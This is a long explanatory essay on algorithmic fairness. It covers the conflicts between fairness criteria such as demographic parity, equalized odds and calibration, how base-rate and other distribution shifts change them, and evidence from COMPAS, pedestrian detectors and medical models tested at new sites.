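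People also seem more willing to see bias in a machine than in themselves. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, asked participants to make decisions and then to assess either those decisions or the decisions of an algorithm trained on them. Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions than in their own, even when the two sets were the same, and were more likely to correct the algorithm's. On Kelly's theory, such blind spots arise because people check their own conduct against norms they already accept, so they usually pass. Showing recruiters their own past choices as the output of a program might therefore help them notice a prejudice.

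Machine bias can also be easier to repair, since changing what a cost-prediction model predicts is much simpler than changing how thousands of doctors think. But these advantages depend on access to how the system works. Johnson (2020) notes that companies often keep the workings of commercial software secret, and that even its programmers may be unable to explain a given result. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the law would have to change before algorithms could fulfil their promise as detectors of bias. The advantages also depend on stable conditions, because someone has to repeat the tests whenever the applicants change.

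### One program for every employer

Critics of "algorithmic monoculture", the use of a single algorithm for all decisions of a certain type, worry that it could shut the same people out everywhere. Suppose five employers each screen out 35% of qualified applicants by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, a qualified person who applies to all five has about a 0.5% chance (0.35⁵) of being rejected by every one. If they all use the same program, that chance is 35%. Kathleen Creel, one of the main critics, argues that the people excluded could reasonably reject such a system if an easy alternative existed, such as adding some randomness to each firm's choices.

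Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that passing more screens does not create more jobs. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten will go without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Firms that share an algorithm still have to move down the list when their first choice has taken another job, so a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another.

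In one example, two firms take turns hiring one candidate each from a pool of three. If they share an algorithm, it can rank the candidates in six ways, and a given candidate comes last and gets no job in two of them. If they use separate algorithms, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and the candidate gets no job in 12. The chance of getting no job is one in three either way, if every ranking is equally likely.

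Whether a shared algorithm is more likely than separate ones to exclude a whole group depends on what is known about their biases. If every algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a whole group, while separate ones might not. If no algorithm has such an extreme bias, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but separate ones occasionally could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome can be traced to one ranking.

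Their reply works best when the number of places is fixed. A lender whose software undervalues a group can usually make fewer loans, so an error shared across lenders could leave more people without credit overall. Hedden and Raghavan find more merit in a different objection, that a single algorithm wastes information. Several different algorithms of similar quality can correct one another's mistakes, and they are more likely to try unfamiliar kinds of candidates. Combining them into one large algorithm could preserve at least the first benefit, but it is unclear whether competing firms could do this.

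Using several algorithms protects applicants only if the algorithms really differ. If five employers train separate programs on similar old records, all five programs may fail to recognise certificates that have since been renamed. Applicants with those certificates would then be rejected by all five employers for the same reason, and each employer would have to find and fix the fault separately.

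## Fairness criteria and what a change in base rates does to them

An employer looking for a fault like the renamed certificates could compare any of several rates between groups. A fairness criterion is a rule about which of these rates should be equal. The best-known criteria conflict when base rates differ.

### Four criteria and a legal test

The criteria are easiest to compare as formulas. Let *A* be an applicant's group and *S* her score. *Y* is 1 if she is qualified, and *D* is 1 if the program selects her; each is 0 otherwise. The selection rate of group *a* is then P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *a*), the probability that the program selects a member of that group.

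- Demographic parity means equal selection rates: P(*D* = 1 | *A* = a) = P(*D* = 1 | *A* = b).
- Equalized odds means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = y, *A* = a) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = y, *A* = b), both for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Predictive parity means equal predictive values: P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *A* = a) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *A* = b).
- Calibration within groups means that a score equals the actual frequency of the outcome, whatever the group: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = s, *A* = a) = s, for every score and every group.

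Equalized odds requires qualified applicants to have the same chance of selection in every group, and likewise for unqualified applicants. Predictive parity requires selected applicants to be equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they come from. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, regardless of who is qualified, so if base rates differ, even a program that never makes a mistake will violate it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to jobs and university places, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but difficult to justify for predicting crime.

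A program can have calibration without predictive parity, or predictive parity without calibration. Suppose a calibrated program selects everyone who scores above 0.5. If the selected members of one group all score 0.9 and those of another all score 0.6, the predictive values are 90% and 60%. Chouldechova also uses a weaker form of calibration, in which a given score must correspond to the same true frequency in both groups but need not equal that frequency.

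American employment regulators have long used a rough test of demographic parity. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they divide a group's selection rate by that of the race, sex or ethnic group with the highest rate. They generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that selects 50% of male applicants therefore has to select at least 40% of female applicants to pass. An employer that fails may still be within the law if it can show that its selection method is job-related and that the business needs it.

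Ferrara points out that fixed cut-offs of this kind are unreliable for small groups. An employer that selects four of ten men and three of ten women fails with a ratio of 0.75, but selecting one more woman would make the rates equal.

The rule may not last much longer. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Guidelines' approach to disparate impact is inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. Federal personnel rules dropped their references to the Guidelines on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, projected that it would take final action to rescind the Guidelines in November 2026, effective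 January 2027, the National Law Review reported. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Developers can still use the ratio as a measure even if the Guidelines are rescinded.

### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict became widely known through ProPublica's 2016 report on COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that many American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk label. Northpointe replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups, and other researchers showed that the scores were well calibrated.

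ProPublica had in effect tested COMPAS for equalized odds and Northpointe had tested it for predictive parity, and both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the cut-offs people had proposed, but had unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs.

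Simple arithmetic shows why COMPAS could not pass both tests. Let *p* be a group's base rate, and write TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates. The program flags a share *p* × TPR of the group correctly and a share (1 − *p*) × FPR wrongly. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives the odds that a flagged person is a true case. With PPV for the predictive value, this means:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [TPR / FPR]

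By Chouldechova's equation, if two groups have the same predictive value but different base rates, the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate must differ between them, so the program cannot satisfy equalized odds. Among useful programs, the only exception is one that never flags anyone wrongly.

In the Broward County data, the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The odds of reoffending were 0.51 / 0.49, or 1.04, for Black defendants and 0.39 / 0.61, or 0.64, for white defendants. If the predictive values are equal and COMPAS flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the false positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

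Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before a cut-off is set. They considered calibration together with two "balance" conditions. The average score of true cases must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of false cases. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

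Suppose a score is calibrated in two groups, and that true cases have the same average score *x* in both groups and false cases have the same average score *y*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p* / (1 − *p*). If the groups have different base rates, both can satisfy this equation only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means that every true case scores 1 and every false case scores 0.

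Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge or a recruiter as much as to software.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. If two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), their selection rates differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). With different base rates, the selection rates can be equal only if TPR equals FPR. The program then selects qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, which is no better than selecting at random.

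### Whether fairness requires equal rates

If no system can satisfy every criterion, either all systems are unfair or some of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden takes the second view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He argues that ten of the eleven criteria he considers, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, are not requirements.

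Hedden imagines giving each person a coin at random and sending each person at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is weighted and labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could do better. Hedden then supposes that the coins land heads in exact proportion to their labels.

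| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, yet every other rate in the table differs. Most people in Room A have coins far from 0.5, while everyone in Room B has a coin close to 0.5 and is therefore harder to predict. Hedden thinks the algorithm is plainly fair to everyone in both rooms, and he concludes that fairness cannot require any of these rates to be equal. Only calibration within groups holds in every version of the example. He also defends it directly, arguing that without it the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups.

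Hedden still accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that a calibrated algorithm can be unfair for other reasons. He also notes that race, unlike the rooms in his example, affects people's circumstances and is tied to a history of oppression.

Some critics think this difference undermines the argument. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply by Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, who argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives that coin's chance of heads, but job applicants have no such label, so a hiring program has to judge each of them by how similar people did in the past.

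Others object to calibration, the criterion that Hedden keeps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Hu that, unless a score is perfectly accurate, one calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, will not be calibrated for every other group to which those people belong. If Hu is right, an imperfect score cannot mean the same thing for everyone.

The same entry describes a criterion from Lazar and Stone that handles both the coins and more realistic cases. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The coin algorithm passes because nobody can predict Room B any better. A hiring program might fail because its makers never collected good data on graduates of certain colleges. Hedden's example seems to show that fairness does not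 strictly require equal error rates. But an auditor who finds unequal ones still has a good reason to ask whether the group is hard to predict or the developers neglected it.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that any of these measures can establish much about fairness, because an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely related to what happens to people. For example, the same calibrated risk score can lead to help in one place and jail in another.

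### When one group's base rate changes

The impossibility results describe a system at one moment, but base rates change. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan imagine a hospital whose model satisfies equalized odds on data from 2019. By 2023, environmental factors have made the disease much more common in one group of patients. They assume that sick patients in each group look as they did before, and so do healthy ones. In this kind of change, called base-rate shift, P(*X* | *Y*, *A*) stays the same while P(*Y* = 1 | *A*) changes, where *X* is the model's inputs, *Y* is whether the patient has the disease, and *A* is the patient's group.

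The model still satisfies equalized odds in 2023. It computes scores from the inputs, so if sick patients have the same mix of symptoms as before, the same share of them will score above the threshold. The same is true of healthy patients. Each group therefore keeps its TPR and FPR however many of its members fall ill. If the model had missed a larger share of sick patients in one group in 2019, that gap would also remain in 2023.

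Selection rates and predictive values do depend on the base rate:

selection rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

PPV = *p* × TPR / selection rate

The job-screening program that selected 310 of 1,000 applicants might initially have all the same rates for a second group. Many unqualified people in that group might then stop applying, perhaps because another employer has hired them, raising the group's base rate to 50%.

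| | First group | Second group, before | Second group, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 31% | 31% | 45% |
| Predictive value | 77% | 77% | 89% |

The ratio of the selection rates falls from 1 to 0.31 / 0.45, or 0.69, well below four-fifths. The employer would have failed the four-fifths test as soon as the second group's base rate passed about 41%. Predictive parity no longer holds either, with a gap of 12 percentage points.

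The first group now appears to be at a disadvantage, although nothing about it has changed. A qualified applicant from that group still has an 80% chance of selection, the same as a qualified applicant from the second. The program is as fair as before under equalized odds but has become biased under demographic parity. A regulator who sees only the selection rates cannot tell this case from one in which the program has started to undervalue the first group.

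Demographic parity can survive a base-rate shift, but only under an exact condition, which comes from a theorem of Asiaee and Aryan. Write Δ for TPR − FPR, a measure of how well the program separates true cases from false ones in a group. The selection rate is then FPR + *p*Δ, so a change in the base rate moves it by Δ times that change. If the two groups had equal selection rates before the shift, they have equal rates afterwards exactly when:

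Δ of group a × change in a's base rate = Δ of group b × change in b's base rate

A program with a Δ of zero in both groups is useless, but it always meets this condition. A program with equalized odds has the same Δ in both groups, so if that Δ isn't zero, the program meets the condition only when both base rates change by the same number of percentage points.

Equal proportional changes in base rates do not generally preserve parity in selection rates. Suppose the program has a true positive rate (TPR) of 80% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 10% in one group, where the base rate is 30%. In the other group, the TPR is 75%, the FPR is 20% and the base rate is 20%. The program selects 31% of each group. If both base rates grow by half, to 45% and 30%, while the TPRs and FPRs stay the same, the selection rates become 41.5% and 36.5%. Base rate increases of 11 and 14 percentage points would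 have preserved parity. The change in a group's selection rate is the change in its base rate multiplied by the difference between its TPR and FPR, so both selection rates would have risen by 7.7 points (0.7 × 11 and 0.55 × 14).

The condition for preserving predictive parity is different and follows from the odds equation above. Because TPR / FPR stays fixed, equal predictive values stay equal only if the shift multiplies the base-rate odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), by the same factor in both groups. In the hiring example, the second group's odds rose from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 2.33, while the first group's did not change.

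Calibration fails in the same way. If the scores were calibrated at first, an applicant from the second group with a score of 0.5 had a 50% chance of being qualified. Her odds are now 2.33 to 1, or a probability of about 70%. The base-rate shift therefore breaks calibration, the one criterion Hedden considers necessary for fairness, while equalized odds, which he rejects as a requirement, still holds exactly.

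An employer who knows or can estimate the new base rate can recalibrate by multiplying the odds implied by each score in the second group by 2.33. But if the cut-off stays the same, more of that group's members will pass it, both qualified and unqualified, so its TPR and FPR will usually rise and equalized odds will fail. The impossibility results make some such loss unavoidable because the two groups now have different base rates.

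Restoring demographic parity can also make other measures worse. Asiaee and Aryan tested a method that estimates the new base rates, corrects the scores and sets a separate threshold for each group. On artificial data in which the two groups' base rates swapped from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%, the method cut the gap in selection rates from about 11 percentage points to 2. But accuracy fell from 82.7% to about 81%, and the equalized odds gap, which is the sum of the differences in TPR and FPR, rose from about 3 points to 15. Separate thresholds may also count as unfair in themselves, since two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their group.

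### When true and false cases change too

The whole analysis of base-rate shift depends on the assumption that true cases and false cases each look the same as before the shift. Asiaee and Aryan consider this assumption most plausible when the change comes from baseline risk or exposure. If polluted water makes a disease more common in one district, the new patients will probably have the same symptoms as earlier ones. The paper's experiments support the formulas but give little evidence of how often the assumption holds in practice, because the researchers built the shift to satisfy it, both in the artificial data and in the tests on income records.

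The assumption is harder to defend when the inputs help to cause the outcome, as they often do in hiring and lending. Suppose instead that the second group's base rate rises from 30% to 50% because 200 of every 1,000 applicants, who were unqualified, become qualified by taking a new course. The program does not recognise the course's certificate, so it selects the same 310 people as before. If the course takers were typical of unqualified applicants, 20 of them are among those 310. The program now selects 260 of 500 qualified applicants, so the true positive rate drops from 80% to 52%.

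The base rate has risen by the same amount as in the earlier example, but the effects are reversed. Both groups still have a selection rate of 31%, so demographic parity holds and the employer passes the four-fifths test, but equalized odds fails by 28 percentage points. An employer who had read that equalized odds is safe when base rates change would check the wrong criterion.

A base rate can also rise because a group comes to include more people of a kind already represented in the program's data. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. Suppose that this remains true over time and only the mix of inputs changes. If some coins in Hedden's Room B are swapped so that 15 are labelled 0.6 and five are labelled 0.4, the base rate rises from 50% to 55%. The true positive rate rises from 60% to 82%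 and the false positive rate from 40% to 67%. Calibration still holds because the labels are still correct, but equalized odds does not.

A group's recorded base rate can change even when the people in it have not. If police make more arrests in one neighbourhood, its recorded rate of reoffending rises even if behaviour stays the same, and the extra cases may involve less serious offences. If doctors start testing people without symptoms, they find more cases of a disease, but these are milder and a model trained on earlier patients may miss them. In both situations the recorded positive cases no longer resemble the earlier ones, so there is no reason to expect the old error rates to hold.

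Asiaee and Aryan warn against using a base-rate shift to dismiss fairness concerns that have other sources. An employer whose selection ratio has dropped might favor this explanation because it would mean the program was not at fault. To support it, the employer would need to know how many recent applicants in each group were qualified, including those the program rejected, and to show that the true and false positive rates have not changed.

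## How changes in people, places and conditions create unequal errors

A system can become unfair even if its code stays the same. Base rates can change, and so can the inputs, the mix of groups, the meaning of the outcome and the equipment that records the data. Each kind of change threatens different fairness criteria, so someone who knows what has changed knows which rates to check first.

### Four kinds of change

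Let *A* again be a person's group, *X* the inputs and *Y* the outcome. Group-mix shift is a change in P(*A*), each group's share of the population. Covariate shift is a change in P(*X* | *A*), how common each set of inputs is within a group. Concept shift is a change in P(*Y* | *X*, *A*), how often people in a group with those inputs turn out to be true cases. A base-rate shift changes both P(*X* | *A*) and P(*Y* | *X*, *A*).

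Group-mix shift does the least harm to fairness criteria. If a town gains older residents who resemble those already there, the system's overall rates change, but its error rates for older people and every fairness gap stay the same. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* uses the example of a program that gives a positive result to 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40%, but the gap stays at 40 percentage points. Fixed quotas are an exception. If a hospital enrols patients with the top 3% of scores, an influx of high-scoring patients from one group raises the cut-off for everyone, which changes the error rates in every group.

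Error rates can also become unequal when the makeup of one group changes. Suppose a detector misses 10% of younger pedestrians and 20% of older ones, whatever their sex. If 20% of men and 20% of women are older, it misses 12% of each sex. If a retirement home for women then opens and half the women on the street are older, it misses 15% of women and still 12% of men. For a comparison between the sexes, this is a covariate shift.

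Covariate shift can break demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Scores stay calibrated if they match the true probability for every set of inputs, as they did for Hedden's labelled coins, but real scores are often right only on average. If a score of 0.5 is given to equal numbers of applicants with a 40% chance of being qualified and applicants with a 60% chance, it stops being calibrated when those proportions change.

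Under concept shift, the inputs stay the same, so a fixed program keeps making the same decisions and demographic parity still holds. The other fairness criteria can fail because some of those decisions are now wrong. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) mentions updated diagnostic criteria that fit one group better than the old ones did. The paper treats the result as a base-rate shift, but the newly diagnosed patients may look different from the earlier ones.

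Suppose a hospital's model flags 120 of 1,000 women and 120 of 1,000 men. Under the old diagnostic criteria, 100 people in each group have the disease, and the model flags 80 of them. New criteria then recognise 50 more women, whose symptoms the old criteria did not include. The model flagged only 10 of these women and missed the other 40, whom the old criteria counted as healthy. Its true positive rate for women therefore drops from 80% to 60% (90 of 150), while its predictive value for women rises from 67% to 75%, because ten apparent false alarms now count as correct. Women are now worse off than men under equalized odds, even though a flag is more reliable for women.

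Measurement shift occurs when the people stay the same but the record of them changes. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of images from a different camera and labels that doctors assign differently. A new camera changes the inputs, so it can break any of the fairness criteria if it works better for one group than another. A new code for an illness can do the same if the program reads the codes but does not recognise the new one. A new way of labelling outcomes works like concept shift.

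| Change | Criteria it can break | Criteria that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Group-mix shift | None, if each group's members and the cut-off stay the same | All |
| Covariate shift | Demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity | Calibration, if the score is right for every set of inputs |
| Concept shift | Equalized odds, predictive parity, calibration | Demographic parity |
| New way of measuring inputs | All | None for certain |
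| New way of recording outcomes | Equalized odds, predictive parity, calibration | Demographic parity |

In practice, changes rarely come one at a time. Schrouff and colleagues use the term "compound shift" for several changes that happen together. For example, a new medical device may produce different images and also reach some groups of patients before others. If the patients it reaches first are healthier or sicker than average, the device changes the inputs, the mix of groups and the base rates together.

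### Pedestrians by day and by night

Suppose a self-driving car's detector misses 10% of pedestrians in each of two groups by day, but 20% of one group and 30% of the other at night. If 10% of the driving is at night, the overall miss rates are 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11% and 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. The company then starts a late taxi service, which raises the share of driving done at night to 60%, and the miss rates become 16% and 22%. The gap has grown from 1 percentage point to 6, although the detector hasn't changed. A miss rate is one minus the true positive rate, so equalized odds now fails by at least 6 points.

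This calculation assumes that the same share of each group's encounters with the car happens at night. If the shares differ, a gap can appear even when the detector works equally well for both groups in any given light. Suppose it misses 10% of everyone by day and 30% of everyone at night. If 20% of the first group's encounters happen at night and 50% of the second group's do, it misses 14% of the first group and 20% of the second. Collecting more pictures of the second group would be a poor remedy, because the detector misses more people from both groups in the dark.

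Real pedestrian detectors get worse at night, and by different amounts for different people. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two annotators labelled the pedestrians' apparent sex and age, and one dataset already had labels for skin tone. A pedestrian counted as detected if the detector's box overlapped the correct box by more than half.

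| Average miss rate | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Across all the images, the detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the picture. The detectors missed women hardly more often than men by day, but at night all eight missed women more often, and the difference was statistically significant for six.

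The skin-tone gap grew from 0.15 points by day to 3.16 at night, but the detectors missed light-skinned people more often, and neither average gap was significant. An earlier version of the study was titled *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*, and other researchers still cite it for that conclusion.

These figures are limited evidence about darkness because the day and night pictures come partly from different datasets, so the cities and cameras may differ as well as the light. The evidence about rain is weaker still. The rainy images probably contain only about 20 children, since every detector's miss rate for them is a multiple of 5%. Three detectors no longer showed a significant age gap in rain, but with so few children even a large gap can fail a significance test, and the average gap was slightly larger than in dry weather.

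The detectors are also research models from 2021 or earlier, tested on single photographs. A complete vehicle tracks people over time and may carry lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The study therefore does not show how often any car on the road fails to detect a child.

*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) reports different results on skin tone for a newer type of detector, DETR, which uses the transformer design familiar from language models. The study tested DETR on a general collection of photographs of people. In good light, it detected lighter-skinned people better, and in dim light it detected lighter- and darker-skinned people about equally well. In artificially darkened pictures, it still detected lighter-skinned people better. But when the test used only pictures in which everyone had the same skin tone, DETR detected darker-skinned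 people more reliably.

To control for such differences, Pathiraja and colleagues used a driving simulator to put the same figure in the same street under different weather. Skin tone and sex made little difference in the simulator, but the detector again did worse on children, except when they were close to the car. The skin-tone test used only one figure for each tone, and clothes covered most of the skin. The two studies together give strong evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults. Any effect of skin tone seems to depend on the detector and the choice of pictures.

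The gap between groups can also shrink while detection gets worse for everyone, as happened in the simulator. In clear weather, average recall, a measure of how many pedestrians the detector finds, differed by up to 9.45 points between body sizes. In 75% fog, the largest difference was only 3.24 points. A company that tracked only the fairness gap would record this as an improvement.

Posture and obstacles also affect how often detectors miss pedestrians. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors, including three versions of the more recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. At a common confidence setting, hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for hiding part of the head. Detectors also missed people with their legs together 6.8 points more often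 than people in a walking pose, and missed people seen from the side more often than those facing the car or facing away. Side views are especially important because drivers usually see people crossing the road from the side.

A change in the street can disadvantage a protected group through an attribute that is not itself protected, such as posture. If a city allows parking along a road near a school, the parked cars will hide more of a child's body than of an adult's. The detector would then probably miss even more of the children, although neither the children nor the software had changed.

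There are still few tests of how newer detectors perform across skin tones. *InsightBoard* (2026) introduces a tool that shows developers a detector's results by group, lighting and weather. Its case study uses YOLOX, one of the models in the study by Li and colleagues. In the pilot data, skin tone was unknown for 6,614 of 10,344 pedestrians, and only 847 were labeled as having dark skin. If developers split so few people further by light and weather, they could easily mistake chance for bias or miss a real gap.

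### From one hospital to another

Medical studies have directly tested whether a model that is fair in one place remains fair in another. In a 2022 study, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from two American states. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on other American patients, but by as much as 12.86 points on 1,843 patients from Colombia.

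To find out why, the researchers drew a diagram of which variables affect which and tested each variable for a change. When they tested how common the skin conditions were, for example, they first weighted the patients so that age and sex matched in the two countries and could not explain any remaining difference. They found changes in the patients' ages, in how common three of the conditions were, and in the images.

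The analysis also uses known conditions under which a fairness gap stays exactly the same from one place to another. The demographic parity gap stays the same if each group's inputs have the same distribution in both places. The equalized odds gap stays the same if this holds separately for each group's true cases and its false cases. The Colombian data met neither condition.

A second test took place within one Boston hospital. The researchers trained a model on 80% of the records of 17,641 patients in its general intensive care units to predict who would stay more than three days, then used it in the cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the disadvantaged groups differed. The model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units, a change that comparing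 only the size of the gap would have missed.

The researchers adjusted the model's predictions in the general units to satisfy equalized odds across age groups, which cut the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, where the bias was different, the same correction raised the gap to 11.4 points.

For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston tended to be more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston only weakly predicted fairness elsewhere.

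The study also breaks down the gap between two groups after a move into the old gap plus the difference between the changes in their error rates. One model, trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays, wrongly cleared sick men and sick women there about equally often. In Boston, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, producing a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues asked which models a hospital should choose if it can test them only on its own patients. Across 42 comparisons, choosing models whose internal summary of an X-ray revealed the least about the patient's age, sex or race led to smaller fairness gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing models with the smallest gap on the hospital's own patients. They suggested that removing this information might help models stay fair elsewhere, but warned against removing it when an attribute such as sex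 affects the disease.

Two years later, Parikh and colleagues argued that removing the information can itself create bias. If the summary has the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions, a condition called demographic parity. When a disease is more common in one group than in another, a model that meets this condition must make errors, and the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease, the error rates must total at least 20 percentage points.

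A less drastic method matches the summaries across groups only among people with the same outcome. This produces equalized odds, even when base rates shift. On a standard set of income records, the equalized odds gap was 0.28 for an ordinary model, 0.40 after full removal and 0.08 after matching by outcome. On a set of crime data, however, matching by outcome raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.28. Matching can also hide real differences. If one group's patients tend to be sicker at diagnosis, the method has to give the same summary to severe cases in that group and mild cases in the other.

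These results do not refute the earlier comparison, which measured real X-ray models. But Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods fail to remove the information they target, and suspect that earlier benefits came from this failure. A hospital might still use the amount of demographic information as a rough guide when choosing between models, though it has less reason to think that a model without any would be fair.

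Better accuracy at a new site does not guarantee fairness. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* describes a test at the US Veterans Health Administration of a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. Retraining improved the model's accuracy, but disparities remained for several groups, including Hispanic patients. Researchers don't know whether many other medical systems have similar disparities, because studies rarely make equity a main concern, according to the review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*.

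### Training for changes that have not happened yet

Developers can try to keep a system fair under changes they expect. One method, from Singh and colleagues, keeps only inputs that meet the conditions for a fairness gap to carry over to the new setting. It cannot handle a direct change in the outcome, such as a new base rate or a new way of labelling. Schrouff and colleagues found that it would have left no usable inputs in the intensive care example.

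*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) recommends that an expert draw the causal routes by which a group attribute could affect the data and decide which are fair. The fairest model is then the one that would perform best on data without the unfair routes, even if no such data exist. Fairness becomes a problem of distribution shift, from the data developers have to the data they think ought to exist. On this view, fairness methods often conflict because they make different assumptions about what is wrong with the data.

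The September 2026 work on distributional stability starts from a range of possible populations. For demographic parity, the method works as follows:

1. The developers choose a range for one group's share of the population, such as 10% to 90%.
2. They draw many shares from that range and train a separate model for each, giving people from one group more or less weight so that the data imitate that population.
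3. They choose a target for the overall selection rate.
4. They combine the models, choosing the weights that give the lowest estimated error while keeping the selection rate close to the target across the whole range.

The distributional stability paper proves that, with high probability, the combined model's selection rate stays within a calculable distance of the target for every share in the range, so developers do not need to know in advance which share they will meet. In a test on census data, models trained on Californians were applied to 11 other states, and the combined model stayed closer to its target than the alternatives in every state. On another set of income records, however, it lost more accuracy than the alternatives when all had to meet a strict demographic parity limit.

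The guarantee is narrower than the phrase "fairness under shift" suggests, because it assumes that only the group mix changes. Such a change doesn't affect the gap between the groups, so the method adds to an ordinary fairness limit only by controlling the overall selection rate. That rate still varied somewhat across the 11 states, because their residents differed from Californians in more than the group mix. The method also wouldn't protect the pedestrians in the night-driving example, where the groups' shares never change.

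Researchers have developed separate theories for other kinds of shift, including covariate shift and shifts of limited size, as *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* notes. All of these theories require developers to guess beforehand what will change, and usually by how much. If the guess is too narrow, it may miss the change that occurs, but if it is too wide, preparing for conditions that never occur can make the system less accurate. Test collections have the same limit. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) offers 100,000 face images in four visual domains, but a model that is fair across those four may still be unfair in others.

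Data from the place where a system will be used can improve developers' guess about how conditions there will differ. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some of this data before choosing a method, so that developers can test which variables differ. They also suggest running a system at a new hospital without letting it influence care until its results there are known. However, a small sample may miss a real difference, and a sample taken before release cannot include later changes.

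## How retraining and feedback change bias after deployment

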